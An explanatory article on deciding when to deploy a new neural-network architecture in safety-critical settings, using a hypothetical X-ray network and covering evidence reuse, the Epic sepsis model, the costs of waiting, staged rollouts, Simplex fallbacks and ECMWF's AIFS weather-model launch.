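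*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) assumes the assessor has some prior confidence in both settings. Its example is a car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city, where difficult situations fall from 14% to 9% of all situations. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse. After 200 failure-free summer situations, confidence in the safety claim is 84.4% with no winter record and 89.9% with 1,000 failure-free winter situations. Those 1,000 winter situations replace about 120 summer ones, and the benefit levels off as the winter record grows.

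If the X-ray network followed the same pattern, 1,000 images without an error at one hospital would save the next hospital about 120 images, provided both used exactly the same network. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues keep the car itself unchanged and leave changes to the system for future work. The calculation by Zhao and colleagues can cover a new version of a car, but the assessor has to supply the confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. That confidence is hard to justify for a retrained neural network.

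### One architecture, many different models

Two networks with the same architecture, training procedure and training data can still behave differently. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 and varied only the random seed, which sets the random parts of training, such as the initial weights. The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary test photographs, but their accuracy varied much more on altered photographs, especially pixelated ones. Networks trained to detect diabetic eye disease showed a similar pattern when the images came from a type of camera absent from their training data.

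D'Amour and colleagues call the cause underspecification. Many sets of weights do equally well on the training data and the ordinary test, so chance determines how the network handles other inputs. They recommend testing each trained model under the conditions that matter for its use, because an ordinary accuracy score doesn't show which models will do well under those conditions.

Language models can vary even more. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of the transformer BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On the standard test, the copies' accuracy ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%. But on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence does not follow from the first, some copies got every pair wrong and the best got 66.2% right. A hospital that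 wants a model to draft X-ray reports could copy another hospital's architecture, data and settings exactly and still get a model that confuses who did what.

Changing the training recipe has a larger effect on ordinary accuracy. In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) retrained the 2015 ResNet-50 design with newer methods and no extra data, raising its ImageNet accuracy from about 76% to 80.4%. TorchVision's developers, who maintain a widely used software library, later reached 80.9% with their own recipe, so the gain did not depend on one team's settings.

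This gain of four to five points is at least twice the two-point gap between the X-ray company's candidates. If the company trained the older network with an older recipe, the recipe may explain the whole gap. The company should train both designs with equally good recipes and several random seeds before comparing them.

Some knowledge about an architecture applies to every model that uses it. For example, no training can remove the memory limit of state-space models, and a bug in shared code can affect everyone who runs that code. But how often a network gives a wrong answer depends on its weights and inputs, so you cannot determine your model's error rate from other people's models.

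### A sepsis model in hundreds of hospitals

The Epic sepsis model shows how little wide adoption can prove. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, built it to warn hospital staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic developed it on about 405,000 patient encounters from three health systems, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. It used logistic regression, which is decades old, so it would have passed any rule based on age or adoption.

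*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model gave a patient who developed sepsis a higher score than one who did not 63% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and Epic had reported 76% to 83%. At the alert level studied, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, yet it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of those alerts were for patients who had sepsis.

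Results from one hospital system may not apply to others. Wong and colleagues also defined sepsis differently from Epic, which could account for part of the gap. Even so, the problem had not come to public attention before outsiders measured it, despite hundreds of adoptions.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, found a further problem at the same university. When they counted predictions from a patient's whole stay, the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time. The figure fell to 62% for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It was 53%, barely better than guessing, for predictions made before doctors had ordered a blood culture, a common test for suspected serious infection. The model may have picked up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. Staff who saw high scores for patients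 they were already treating could easily have concluded that the model worked.

In 2022, Epic released a second version and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. This may well improve the predictions, but it makes other hospitals' experience less useful. Each hospital that follows the advice has its own weights, so its model counts as a separate component under the proven-in-use conditions. A good result at one hospital is a reason to test the second version at another, but it cannot replace that test.

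### Why user numbers overstate the evidence

An adoption count records how many organisations chose a design, but it is weak evidence of how much they used it. Analog Devices warns that shipped devices may be sitting in storage as spares. Similarly, many people download a model, try it for an afternoon and never run it again. This is why a proven-in-use claim requires operating hours. For the X-ray network, the equivalent is the number of images that it read and someone checked.

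Failures are also easy to miss. Another part of the system may correct a mistake before it causes harm, so the failure never enters the record. If a radiologist reads every X-ray after the software, a hospital may go years without an injury from a missed collapsed lung because the radiologist catches the software's errors. Another hospital cannot rely on that record if it plans to let the software clear some images alone.

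People don't report every failure they notice either. Analog Devices mentions that users are used to tolerating software glitches, which can disappear quickly and be hard to reproduce. The formula for failure-free hours can take this into account. If people report only a fraction r of failures, reported failures occur at a rate of rλ, and the record has to be longer:

t = −ln(1 − C) / (rλ)

If only one failure in ten is reported, running a single unit for two years without a reported failure shows only that the failure rate is below 1.7 × 10⁻³ per hour, or one failure every 24 days. ASIL D would require 12 billion hours of operation without a reported failure, instead of 1.2 billion. For most neural networks, nobody knows what fraction of failures is reported, so a company cannot make this correction with any confidence. It can only look for users who check the outputs systematically and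 give their records more weight.

Adopters copy one another. Suppose half of all products of some kind are unsafe, and a hospital that tests one carefully judges it correctly 70% of the time. If two hospitals test a product independently and both approve it, the chance that it is unsafe is 0.3² / (0.3² + 0.7²), or 16%. If 98 more hospitals then buy it because the first two did, it has 100 users, but the chance that it is unsafe is still 16%. Economists call this an information cascade. If ten hospitals had tested it independently and all approved it, the chance would be about 0.02%. Real tests are less independent, because hospitals often use similar data and overlook the same things.

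The X-ray company can learn more by asking a few existing users what they tested, on which patients, and with what results than by counting all the users. Analog Devices similarly suggests that companies arguing that a product is "proven in use" show that it has gone into, say, ten different applications, because ten teams will then have validated it with a wider range of inputs.

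## What waiting costs

A design gets a record of use only if some organisations adopt it before it has one. Others can wait for that record, but waiting has drawbacks. Suppose the hospitals that use the X-ray company's software see 1,000 patients with a collapsed lung each year. The newer network would catch 950 of them and the older one 930, so the software would miss 20 more collapsed lungs for each year of waiting, although radiologists will catch some of those.

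### Known faults and ageing software

A waiting period can also delay repairs, because a repair may change the architecture. Registers, the blank tokens that remove artefacts from vision transformers, add learned values that the original model lacks. If that makes the repaired model a new design, its two-year wait began in September 2023, when registers were published. A hospital that followed the rule could have used the original vision transformer from October 2022, but could not have used the repaired version until September 2025.

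The company also has to keep its current system running while it waits. Software libraries drop support for old chips and operating systems, so someone has to patch the system or move it to newer ones. Hosted models are harder to keep running because many are available for only 12 to 16 months. A company that relies on one during a two-year wait will probably have to replace it at least once and validate its product again.

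### When a wait pays for itself

Waiting prevents harm if the new design has a serious hidden flaw and someone finds it before the wait ends. The cost is the harm that the new design would have prevented in the meantime. On average, waiting T years pays if

p × d × F > b × T

Here p is the chance of a serious hidden flaw, d is the share of such flaws that people find during the wait, F is the harm such a flaw would do before anyone caught it in use, and b is the harm the new design prevents each year.

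For the X-ray company, b is 20 missed collapsed lungs. With a two-year wait, a 10% chance of a flaw and d = 0.3, waiting is worthwhile only if F is above 20 × 2 / (0.1 × 0.3), or about 1,333 missed collapsed lungs. The hospitals see 1,000 cases a year, so for F to be that large, the newer network would have to miss every case for about 16 months without anyone noticing.

Other inputs give very different answers. In the table, a d of 0.75 corresponds to a median discovery time of one year, and the other values of d correspond to about 4.2 years.

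| Case | b | T | p | d | Waiting pays if F is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 20 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1,333 |
| Flaw more likely | 20 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 267 |
| Faster discovery | 20 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 533 |
| Longer wait | 20 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.56 | 1,786 |
| Large advantage | 200 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 13,333 |
| Small advantage | 2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 133 |
| Small advantage, likely flaw, faster discovery | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 11 |

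Waiting is clearly right when the new design is barely safer than the old one. If b is zero, any chance of finding a serious flaw justifies the wait on safety grounds.

A longer wait is harder to justify than a short one if people find a constant share of the remaining flaws each year. With a median discovery time of 4.2 years, they find 15% of all the flaws in the first year but only 8% in the fifth, while each year of waiting leads to the same 20 missed collapsed lungs. The first year of waiting is justified if F is above about 1,300, and the fifth only if F is above about 2,500. If discovery starts slowly, the second or third year could be more useful than the first.

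F is largest when the harm continues after someone notices the flaw. Suppose a flaw injures 12 people a month and goes unnoticed for six months. If the company can switch the software off that day, F is 72. If the software runs in implants that surgeons need ten years to replace, and the injuries continue at the same rate until then, F is about 1,500. With the starting values, waiting is worthwhile for the implants but not for the software that the company can switch off. A company can also reduce F by limiting how many people the first version reaches.

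Waiting can cause harm that is just as permanent, since a better network two years later cannot help a patient who has died of a missed collapsed lung. The old design may also have an undiscovered flaw that does more harm the longer the design stays in use, and that harm belongs on the right-hand side of the formula. The formula also treats one accident that kills 1,000 people the same as 1,000 separate deaths, but a regulator may reasonably want more protection against the single large accident.

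### Whether newer designs perform better

The value of b has to come from comparing the two designs, which is easy to get wrong. Seelaboyina and Khan (2026), in *Is a CNN–Transformer Ensemble Worth It*, trained several image networks on the same public collection of chest X-rays and tested them on 25,596 images from other patients for 14 findings, including collapsed lung. The scores below show how often a network ranked an image with a finding above one without it, averaged over the findings. Guessing would score 0.5.

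| Network | Type and date | Initial training | First recipe | Second recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | Convolutional, 2016 | Everyday photographs | 0.808 | 0.805 |
| ViT-B/16 | Vision transformer, 2020 | Everyday photographs | 0.787 | 0.785 |
| Swin-B | Vision transformer, 2021 | Everyday photographs | 0.792 | 0.802 |
| EVA-X-S | Vision transformer, published 2025 | About 520,000 chest X-rays | 0.798 | 0.828 |

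The convolutional network beat both transformers pretrained on everyday photographs, although its lead over Swin-B under the second recipe was no larger than the variation between its own training runs. EVA-X-S beat all the others, but only with the second recipe, which follows its developers' settings. A company that tested EVA-X-S with only the first recipe would have concluded that the ten-year-old convolutional design was better.

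The recipe also affected whether doctors could trust the networks' predicted probabilities. DenseNet121's were off by an average of 39 percentage points under the first recipe and about 1 point under the second.

EVA-X-S may owe much of its lead to the extra X-rays, and a company could train an older architecture on extra X-rays too. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) offers some support for updating the training instead of the architecture. It reports that ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional design from 2022, got the best results at outside institutions when it started from weights produced by DINOv3, a newer training method. The two-year rule would allow this combination.

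Seelaboyina and Khan did not test their networks at other institutions, where performance can drop sharply. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) trained seven convolutional designs on each of four public collections and tested them on the other three. When trained on images from a Boston hospital, DenseNet161, a larger relative of DenseNet121, scored 0.879 on other images from that hospital but 0.478 on a collection from Maryland, slightly worse than guessing. ConvNeXt-B scored only 0.760 on the Boston images but 0.741 on the Maryland ones. When both were trained on images from Spain, DenseNet161, the older design, did better than ConvNeXt-B on a Californian collection, scoring 0.646 against 0.533. No design did best in every test. Rafferty and Rajan used the same training settings for all seven, which may have suited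 some better than others.

Architectures can also rank differently when the patients change. *From Adults to Children* (2026) compares two convolutional networks and six broadly pretrained models, all trained on adults' chest X-rays and tested on children's. Seelaboyina and Khan cite it as evidence that the ranking depends on how developers adapt each model and how much the new images differ from the old ones.

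The evidence from driving is similarly mixed. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five object detectors on clear daytime scenes and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The largest fall in any detector's score was 62.9%, at night. DETR, a transformer design from 2020, kept only 69% of its clear-weather score on average, the worst result of the five. It did worse than Faster R-CNN, a convolutional design from 2015. But the most reliable confidence scores came from YOLO detectors from 2023 and 2024.

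These figures probably exaggerate the effect of the weather, because the clear scenes and the bad-weather scenes come from different collections. The night images also contained only 22 trucks, although trucks made up a quarter of the average score. Mahin and colleagues trained each detector once, so luck in training may explain some of the differences.

Newer designs did better in some other tests. *CNS-Bench* (2025) found that VMamba, an image network based on Mamba, withstood gradual changes to images better than transformers and convolutional networks of similar accuracy, but a vision transformer trained with a modern recipe came close. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that, among networks OpenAI had trained on the same data, vision transformers were more accurate and more robust than the older ResNets.

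The X-ray company therefore can't assume that b is positive just because a design is new. It should train each candidate with a recipe that suits it, then test both on X-rays from hospitals that supplied no training images. If the newer network's two-point lead disappears on those X-rays, the company gives up no safety by waiting.

### Automated cars that are slightly safer than people

The RAND researchers Nidhi Kalra and David Groves studied the cost of waiting for better automated cars. Their *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (2017) describes a model that estimates yearly road deaths with and without automated cars. Users have to supply their own assumptions about how quickly people will adopt automated cars, how quickly those cars will improve, whether owners can upgrade them, how much people will drive and how safe ordinary cars will become.

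Kalra and Groves used 500 scenarios to compare allowing sales of automated cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. According to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), earlier introduction saved more lives in the long term in every scenario, and in the short term in most. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* puts the difference at thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30.

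RAND gives two of the scenarios in detail:

| | Sold when 10% safer | Sold when nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 2020 | 2040 |
| Nearly perfect by | 2035 | 2040 |
| 80% of US driving by | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The first automated cars would prevent few deaths. If they were 10% safer and did 1% of the driving, they would prevent about 37 of the roughly 37,000 US road deaths a year. But a delay would also postpone the years when most cars are automated and nearly perfect. The term b × T in the break-even formula assumes a constant yearly benefit, so it understates the benefit lost to a delay for any product whose use is still growing.

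The results depend on the assumption that cars improve faster when more people use them. Kalra and Groves found that waiting could match early introduction only if the cars improved rapidly without widespread use, which they considered implausible. Developers can also learn from simulations and test fleets, and the more they learn that way, the less harm a delay does. The assumption fits the X-ray network less well, because its weights don't improve through use. The company would have to collect checked images and retrain the network, and the retrained network would be a new component without a record.

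The comparison also assumes the 10% advantage, which leaves out the possibility of a hidden flaw in software that every car shares. RAND acknowledges that nobody had an accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety.

Public reaction could also change the result. Kalra warned that a backlash after one crash could halt the industry and lead to the most deaths in the end, and suggested a threshold between slightly safer and nearly perfect. Morrison, an injury researcher, adds in Medical Xpress' *Getting self-driving cars on the road soon might save lives* (2017) that people may tolerate human error more than machine error. RAND discloses that Kalra's spouse was president of a company developing self-driving vehicles, and states that neither the spouse nor the company influenced the work.

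### Everyone waits for someone else

If a fault appears only in use, waiting won't reveal it unless someone else uses the design. Suppose ten companies are considering the same design, and there is a 10% chance that it has such a fault. The fault would cause 1,500 injuries among each company's users before anyone caught it. Going first would cause an average of 150 injuries among a company's users and prevent 40 over two years, so each company would rather let another go first.

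If all ten companies wait two years and then adopt the design together, they will still know nothing about the fault, and they risk 1,500 injuries between them. If one goes first and reports what it finds, the average falls to 150 injuries, but all of that risk falls on the first company's users. Economists call this a free-rider problem. If no company volunteers, the design will satisfy the two-year rule without being any better tested in use.

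People can also give up on a good design too early. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) simulated 1,000 people who choose in turn between two options of unknown quality. Each person picks the option with the better average result so far. If the better option has a run of bad luck at the start, nobody tries it again, so nobody discovers the mistake. The simulated people identified the better option more often when they were split into groups that could not see one another's results.

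A new architecture could lose its chance in the same way if the first hospital to try it has a bad month. Hedden and Raghavan point to research showing that a small share of people who like taking risks can produce enough evidence for everyone. With medical software, relying on early adopters would put the risk on patients who may not have chosen it, so regulators and other hospitals have good reason to help the first hospital pay for close monitoring.

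### Everyone chooses the same design

A preference for proven designs can also lead many organisations to the same few architectures. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that the overall result can be worse when everyone uses the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the alternatives.

In their model, two firms take turns, in random order, hiring one person each from the same candidates. Each firm can make its own ranking or use a shared, more accurate algorithm. If both use the algorithm, the second firm to hire gets the algorithm's second choice. If they make separate rankings, the second firm gets its own first choice unless the other firm has already hired that person. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, either ranking's first choice is better on average than its second, so the second firm benefits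 from using a separate ranking if it is as accurate as the first firm's.

A small example shows the effect. Three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. A firm's own ranking puts the best candidate first 57.1% of the time, and the algorithm does so 59.5% of the time. Under the Mallows model, a standard model of ranking errors that Kleinberg and Raghavan also use, the average value of a firm's hire is:

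| This firm uses | Other firm uses its own ranking | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own ranking | 1.241 | 1.230 |
| The algorithm | 1.272 | 1.233 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, but when both use it, each gets 1.233 instead of 1.241, a loss of only 0.7%. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves that in this type of model, letting firms choose freely never reduces the total value by more than half, though that limit still allows a large loss.

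The theorem does not apply directly to hospitals, which do not compete for patients in this way, but they still benefit from independent opinions. If two hospitals use different networks that each miss 7% of collapsed lungs, and the networks' errors are independent, both will miss about 49 in 10,000 cases. If the hospitals use the same network, a second reading will miss the same 700 cases as the first.

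Different products may not give independent opinions either. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two language models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. Across 71 models on one set of questions, this happened 60% of the time, against 33% if wrong answers were chosen at random. Across 349 models on another set, it happened 42% of the time, against 13% by chance.

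In the larger set, sharing an architecture raised agreement by about 8 percentage points, and coming from the same company raised it by about 7. Models that shared neither still agreed about 40% of the time. More accurate models also had more similar errors, so switching to a different architecture would remove only a small part of the overlap.

Some of the agreement may come from the questions, since a wrong answer can be especially tempting or the answer key can be mistaken. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) also found shared, confident errors between models from different companies, but on only 46 questions, and the overlap was not always statistically significant. When Seelaboyina and Khan averaged five X-ray networks with different designs, the score was only 0.006 higher than that of the best single network, which suggests that many of the networks' errors also overlapped.

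Hedden and Raghavan reply that a single shared algorithm can make problems such as discrimination easier to detect and correct, because the results depend directly on that algorithm. They focus on hiring and leave medicine for later work, but the same reasoning could apply to architectures. After Xiao and colleagues showed that keeping the first four tokens prevents the failure linked to attention sinks, anyone with a similar transformer could use the fix. If ten groups used unrelated designs, each might have to find and repair a different fault.

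Suppose each design has a 10% chance of a serious flaw. If ten hospitals share one design, there is a 10% chance that all ten are affected and a 90% chance that none is. If they use ten independent designs, there is a 65% chance that at least one is affected, but almost no chance that all ten are. Either way, one hospital is affected on average. Variety is safer when hospitals can take over one another's work during a failure, which they can't do if all ten fail together. A shared design is safer when people find its flaws sooner and can fix them quickly. If the fix requires retraining, each hospital still has to test its own new weights.

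## Using a new design before it has a record

The X-ray company can make the first use of its newer design safer by limiting the harm that an unknown fault could do and by planning how to notice it. The usual steps are:

1. List the ways the system could fail and what each failure would cause.
2. Test the finished network on field data that played no part in its development.
3. Run it in shadow, on live inputs but without letting its outputs take effect.
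4. Let it affect a small number of people.
5. Widen its use only if the results meet criteria set in advance.
6. Keep a fallback, a simpler and trusted system that can take over.
7. Decide beforehand which results will lead to withdrawal.

None of these steps depends on the architecture's age, and a newly trained network with an old architecture needs them too.

### Listing failures and testing on new data

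The first step has an established method, failure modes and effects analysis. ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024), a guide for European space projects, adapts it to machine learning. Engineers take each module, go through a standard list of failure modes, and work out what each failure would do to the module and then to the whole system. For the X-ray network, part of the result might look like this:

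| Failure mode | Example | Effect | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function not performed | The network returns no answer | Staff assume the X-ray is clear | Display "not analysed" |
| Function performed wrongly | The network misses a collapsed lung | Treatment starts late | A radiologist reads every X-ray |
| Wrong timing | The answer arrives after the patient leaves | Treatment starts late | Time limit and alarm |
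| Too little input | Part of the image is missing | The network misses a fault at the edge | Check the image size |
| Input out of range | A new scanner uses a different brightness scale | Many wrong answers | Check the pixel values |

Engineers can do this analysis without knowing how the network works inside, so it suits a four-month-old design. But without that knowledge, they can miss faults that come from the architecture. The company should add to the analysis the known faults of related designs, such as sensitivity to one-pixel shifts, and test for each.

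For the second step, the company needs X-rays from hospitals that supplied no training images. If engineers adjust the network after seeing the test results, they need a fresh set of X-rays to test it again.

### Shadow running

In shadow running, the old and new networks process the same live inputs, but the hospital sees only the old network's answers. Suppose one X-ray in 100 shows a collapsed lung, so the 1,000 cases a year come from 100,000 X-rays. Six months of shadow running would cover 50,000 X-rays and about 500 collapsed lungs. If the company's earlier tests were right, the new network would miss about 25 of those collapsed lungs and the old one about 35.

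The cases on which the networks disagree are the most informative. Suppose both networks miss 15 cases, the newer one alone misses another 10, and the older one alone misses another 20. If the networks were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this favourable to the newer one about 5% of the time. Six months of data is therefore just enough to support the newer network's two-point advantage. One month would produce only about five disagreements, too few to tell which network is better.

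These counts are only as accurate as the company's information about which patients had a collapsed lung. If it relies only on the radiologist's reading, a case that the radiologist and both networks miss will count as healthy. Later scans and patient records can reveal some of these cases. The company should also decide beforehand what to do if the shadow network detects a collapsed lung that the radiologist missed, since not reporting it could harm the patient.

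Shadow running cannot show how people will react to the new network. Radiologists who see its answers may come to trust them and look less carefully, and the company can observe that only once the answers take effect.

### Stages and stopping thresholds

The next step is a canary deployment, in which the new system handles a small fraction of cases and the developers increase that fraction while they monitor the results. ECSS also describes a variant in which a router sends each type of input to whichever system handles it better. For example, the X-ray company could use the newer network for adults and keep the older one for children.

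The table shows a possible plan for the X-ray network, in which a radiologist still reads every image. The company stops the rollout as soon as the number of missed collapsed lungs reaches the threshold. The last three columns give the chance of stopping for different true miss rates.

| Stage | X-rays | Collapsed lungs | Stop at | If it misses 5% | If it misses 10% | If it misses 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
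| One hospital | 5,000 | 50 | 7 misses | 1% | 23% | 64% |
| Four hospitals | 20,000 | 200 | 18 misses | 1% | 72% | Over 99% |
| All hospitals, every six months | 50,000 | 500 | 37 misses | 1% | 98% | Almost 100% |

If the network performs as expected, there is only a 1% chance at each stage that the rollout will be stopped. If it performs much worse, the rollout will probably be stopped by the end of the second stage. A network that missed 15% of collapsed lungs would miss seven or eight in the first stage, compared with 75 in the first six months if every hospital had started at once.

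The thresholds are much less sensitive to small differences. A network that missed 7%, no better than the old one, would pass the second stage about five times in six, so the company also needs the direct comparison from shadow running.

Thresholds also fail if people don't find the misses. If follow-up finds only half of them, a network that misses 10% will appear to miss 5%, and the chance that the threshold stops the second stage falls from 72% to 1%.

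Some events should stop the rollout the first time they happen, such as the software attaching one patient's result to another's record. The company should write down all its rules for stopping before the first stage, because people who have spent a year on a product can easily find reasons to excuse a failure that should stop the rollout.

### What the rollout could still miss

Shadow running and the first two live stages would cover about 750 collapsed lungs. If the network always misses a form that accounts for one case in 1,000, there is a 47% chance that the form will not appear among them (0.999⁷⁵⁰). By the formula for failure-free records, 750 cases without a certain kind of error show only that the error affects fewer than one case in 250, at 95% confidence.

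A fault can also appear repeatedly without reaching a threshold. Suppose 2% of patients with a collapsed lung are children and the network misses half of them. The second stage would include four such children, and the network would miss two. The expected total would rise only from 10 misses to about 12, well below the threshold of 18. Counting children separately would help, but with only four cases, it would take a long time to get a clear result.

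More cases from the same hospitals will not reveal a fault that occurs only with a scanner those hospitals don't own. The first four hospitals should therefore differ in their equipment and patients, even though similar hospitals would be easier to manage.

### Switching to a fallback

A rollout limits how many people a fault can reach, but the system also needs protection while it runs. The Simplex architecture, which computer scientist Lui Sha described in a 2001 article, provides this protection for machines such as robots and aircraft. Here "architecture" means the arrangement of the whole system, not the layers of a network. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025), engineers originally developed Simplex to test new and complex controllers safely on critical systems.

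Simplex has three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody fully trusts, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the safe controller doesn't have to do everything the high-performance one does, and might only stop the machine.

Nesti and colleagues tested Simplex on a pendulum that a motor balances upright, with a small neural network as the untrusted controller. The system works as follows:

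1. Sensors measure the angles of the pendulum and of the arm that carries it, and the system calculates how fast both are changing.
2. The monitor combines these four numbers into an instability index. The index is 0 at perfect balance, and below 1 the safe controller should always be able to recover.
3. While the index is below 1, the neural network drives the motor.
4. If the index reaches 1, or the network's command doesn't arrive on time, the safe controller takes over.
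5. The network gets control back only when the index falls below 0.1, which prevents the two controllers from constantly swapping.

A simplified index might be (angle / 20)² + (speed / 100)², with the angle in degrees and the speed in degrees per second. At 10 degrees and 50 degrees per second, the index is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so the network stays in control. At 16 degrees and 70 degrees per second, it is 0.64 + 0.49 = 1.13, so the monitor switches.

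When someone pushed the real pendulum hard, it began to lose its balance under the network's control. The monitor switched to the safe controller, which steadied the pendulum, and the network then took over again.

The second test used a rover that drove itself along a corridor. Its monitor measured the distance to obstacles with a laser sensor, lowered the speed limit as the distance shrank, and finally stopped the rover. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor sent a stop command within a tenth of a second. In another test, they simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands. The monitor limited the speed near the walls, and the rover still reached the end of the corridor.

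These are demonstrations on two small machines, and Nesti and colleagues describe individual runs rather than a failure rate. They also note that one bad command could, in principle, push the pendulum beyond recovery before the next check, so the monitor should predict the next state instead of judging the current one. They left out this prediction because the problem never occurred in their tests and computing time was short. The slowest cycle they measured took 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available.

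A more cautious monitor interrupts more often. The corridor was only about two metres wide, so the researchers kept the rover's side zones small to avoid many needless stops. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes attempts to reduce unnecessary switching by letting the safe and complex parts exchange information.

### Safety cages

ECSS recommends a broader arrangement called a safety cage, a set of rules that block or replace a network's output before it can cause a catastrophe. A rule can prevent a change, such as raising the pressure in a pipe above its limit, or force one, such as shutting the system down.

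The handbook's main example is a lander that uses a neural network to estimate its height above the Moon. If the estimate is too high, the lander may fire its engines too late and crash, while an estimate that is too low wastes some fuel. A conventional algorithm therefore also estimates the height, less precisely but more predictably. The cage compares the two estimates and checks whether the sensor data resemble the network's training data. If the estimates disagree and the data don't resemble the training data, the cage uses the conventional estimate. It can also give that estimate more weight as the lander nears the surface, where an error would be most dangerous.

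The cage must be loose enough to preserve the benefits of the network but tight enough to block dangerous outputs. Switching to the fallback can be dangerous if the system passes through an unsafe state on the way. The cage may also introduce new failure modes, so the engineers have to repeat the failure analysis after designing it.

ECSS advises against using machine learning to guard against failures of machine learning. The X-ray company would go against this advice if its only fallback were its older network, since both networks may miss the same faint cases. An independent reading by a radiologist is a better fallback, but only while the hospital employs enough radiologists to do without the software.

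The company would have more trouble building the monitor. Simple checks can catch a cropped image, an unknown scanner or a disagreement between the two networks. But if the network confidently labels a normal-looking X-ray as clear when the lung has collapsed, its behaviour doesn't reveal the mistake. A monitor that could recognise every such mistake would detect collapsed lungs better than the network does. The pendulum is easier to protect because four measurements show how much danger it is in.

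Many tasks also have no simple fallback. An aircraft in flight cannot stop as a rover can, and no short set of rules can draft an X-ray report. The fallback is then usually a person, who needs enough time and information to take over.

### Weather forecasts from a new design

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) introduced a new design in much this way. Its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) learned from decades of past weather and makes a ten-day forecast in about two and a half minutes. ECMWF published the design in *AIFS* (2024) in June 2024 and put the system into regular service on 25 February 2025, less than nine months later. The two-year rule would have delayed it until June 2026.

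ECMWF had tested the AIFS in real time for much longer than the design had been public. *AIFS Single 1.1.0* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system had run four times a day since October 2023, with forecasts open to everyone, which gave it sixteen months of parallel running before the launch. ECMWF kept the older physics-based model in service beside it, so forecasters can compare the two and choose (ECMWF, 2025).

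The AIFS did well on most measures. Moldovan and colleagues trained version 1.1 on weather up to 2022 and tested it on 2023. In the medium range, it gained 12 to 24 hours on the physics-based model, so its seven-day forecast was about as good as the physics-based model's at six to six and a half days. But it predicted too few days with more than 10 mm of rain, and the physics-based model was better at identifying them. ECMWF's *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues* also lists winds that are too weak around cyclones and too few completely clear or overcast skies.

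A more surprising fault appeared after the launch, when the AIFS began to predict rain at certain fixed points, including one in the English Fens and another in southern Mongolia, even under clear skies. The false rain was often only 1 or 2 mm a day but could reach 25 mm. Pinnington calls this "Rain Pox" in *Adding Land Variables to the AIFS and introduction to Direct Observation Prediction* (2026) and gives two causes: the network had learned a false link from soil moisture to rainfall, and an update to the physics-based model had changed the soil-moisture values that the AIFS received.

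Sixteen months of parallel running gave little protection against this fault, because the version that ECMWF launched used soil moisture as an input and the earlier versions in the public test had not. ECMWF retrained the network with a hundredth of the emphasis on soil moisture, and the false rain disappeared. ECMWF (2025) dates the corrected version to 31 July 2025, five months after the launch, although Moldovan and colleagues give 27 August.

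Waiting two years might not have exposed the fault either. It came from the choice of inputs and the training recipe, and people found it by looking at daily forecasts. Each forecast can be checked against the real weather within days, so errors are much easier to find than in most medical uses.

The fallback was also less independent than it looked, since the AIFS starts each forecast from the physics-based model's estimate of current conditions. ECMWF planned a major upgrade of that model for 2026. In tests, the upgrade increased the AIFS's temperature errors by up to 20%, according to *Implementation of AIFS v2* by Clare, Hahner and colleagues. ECMWF therefore retrained the AIFS on data that included five months from the upgraded model. It gave users about three months to try test versions and replaced both systems on 12 May 2026.

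The retraining worked only partly. Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* that Arctic temperature errors were up to 30% larger than before the upgrade when they compared each version with its own starting data. The difference was less evident against observations. They still considered the new version the right step, because the old one did worse with the upgraded model's data.

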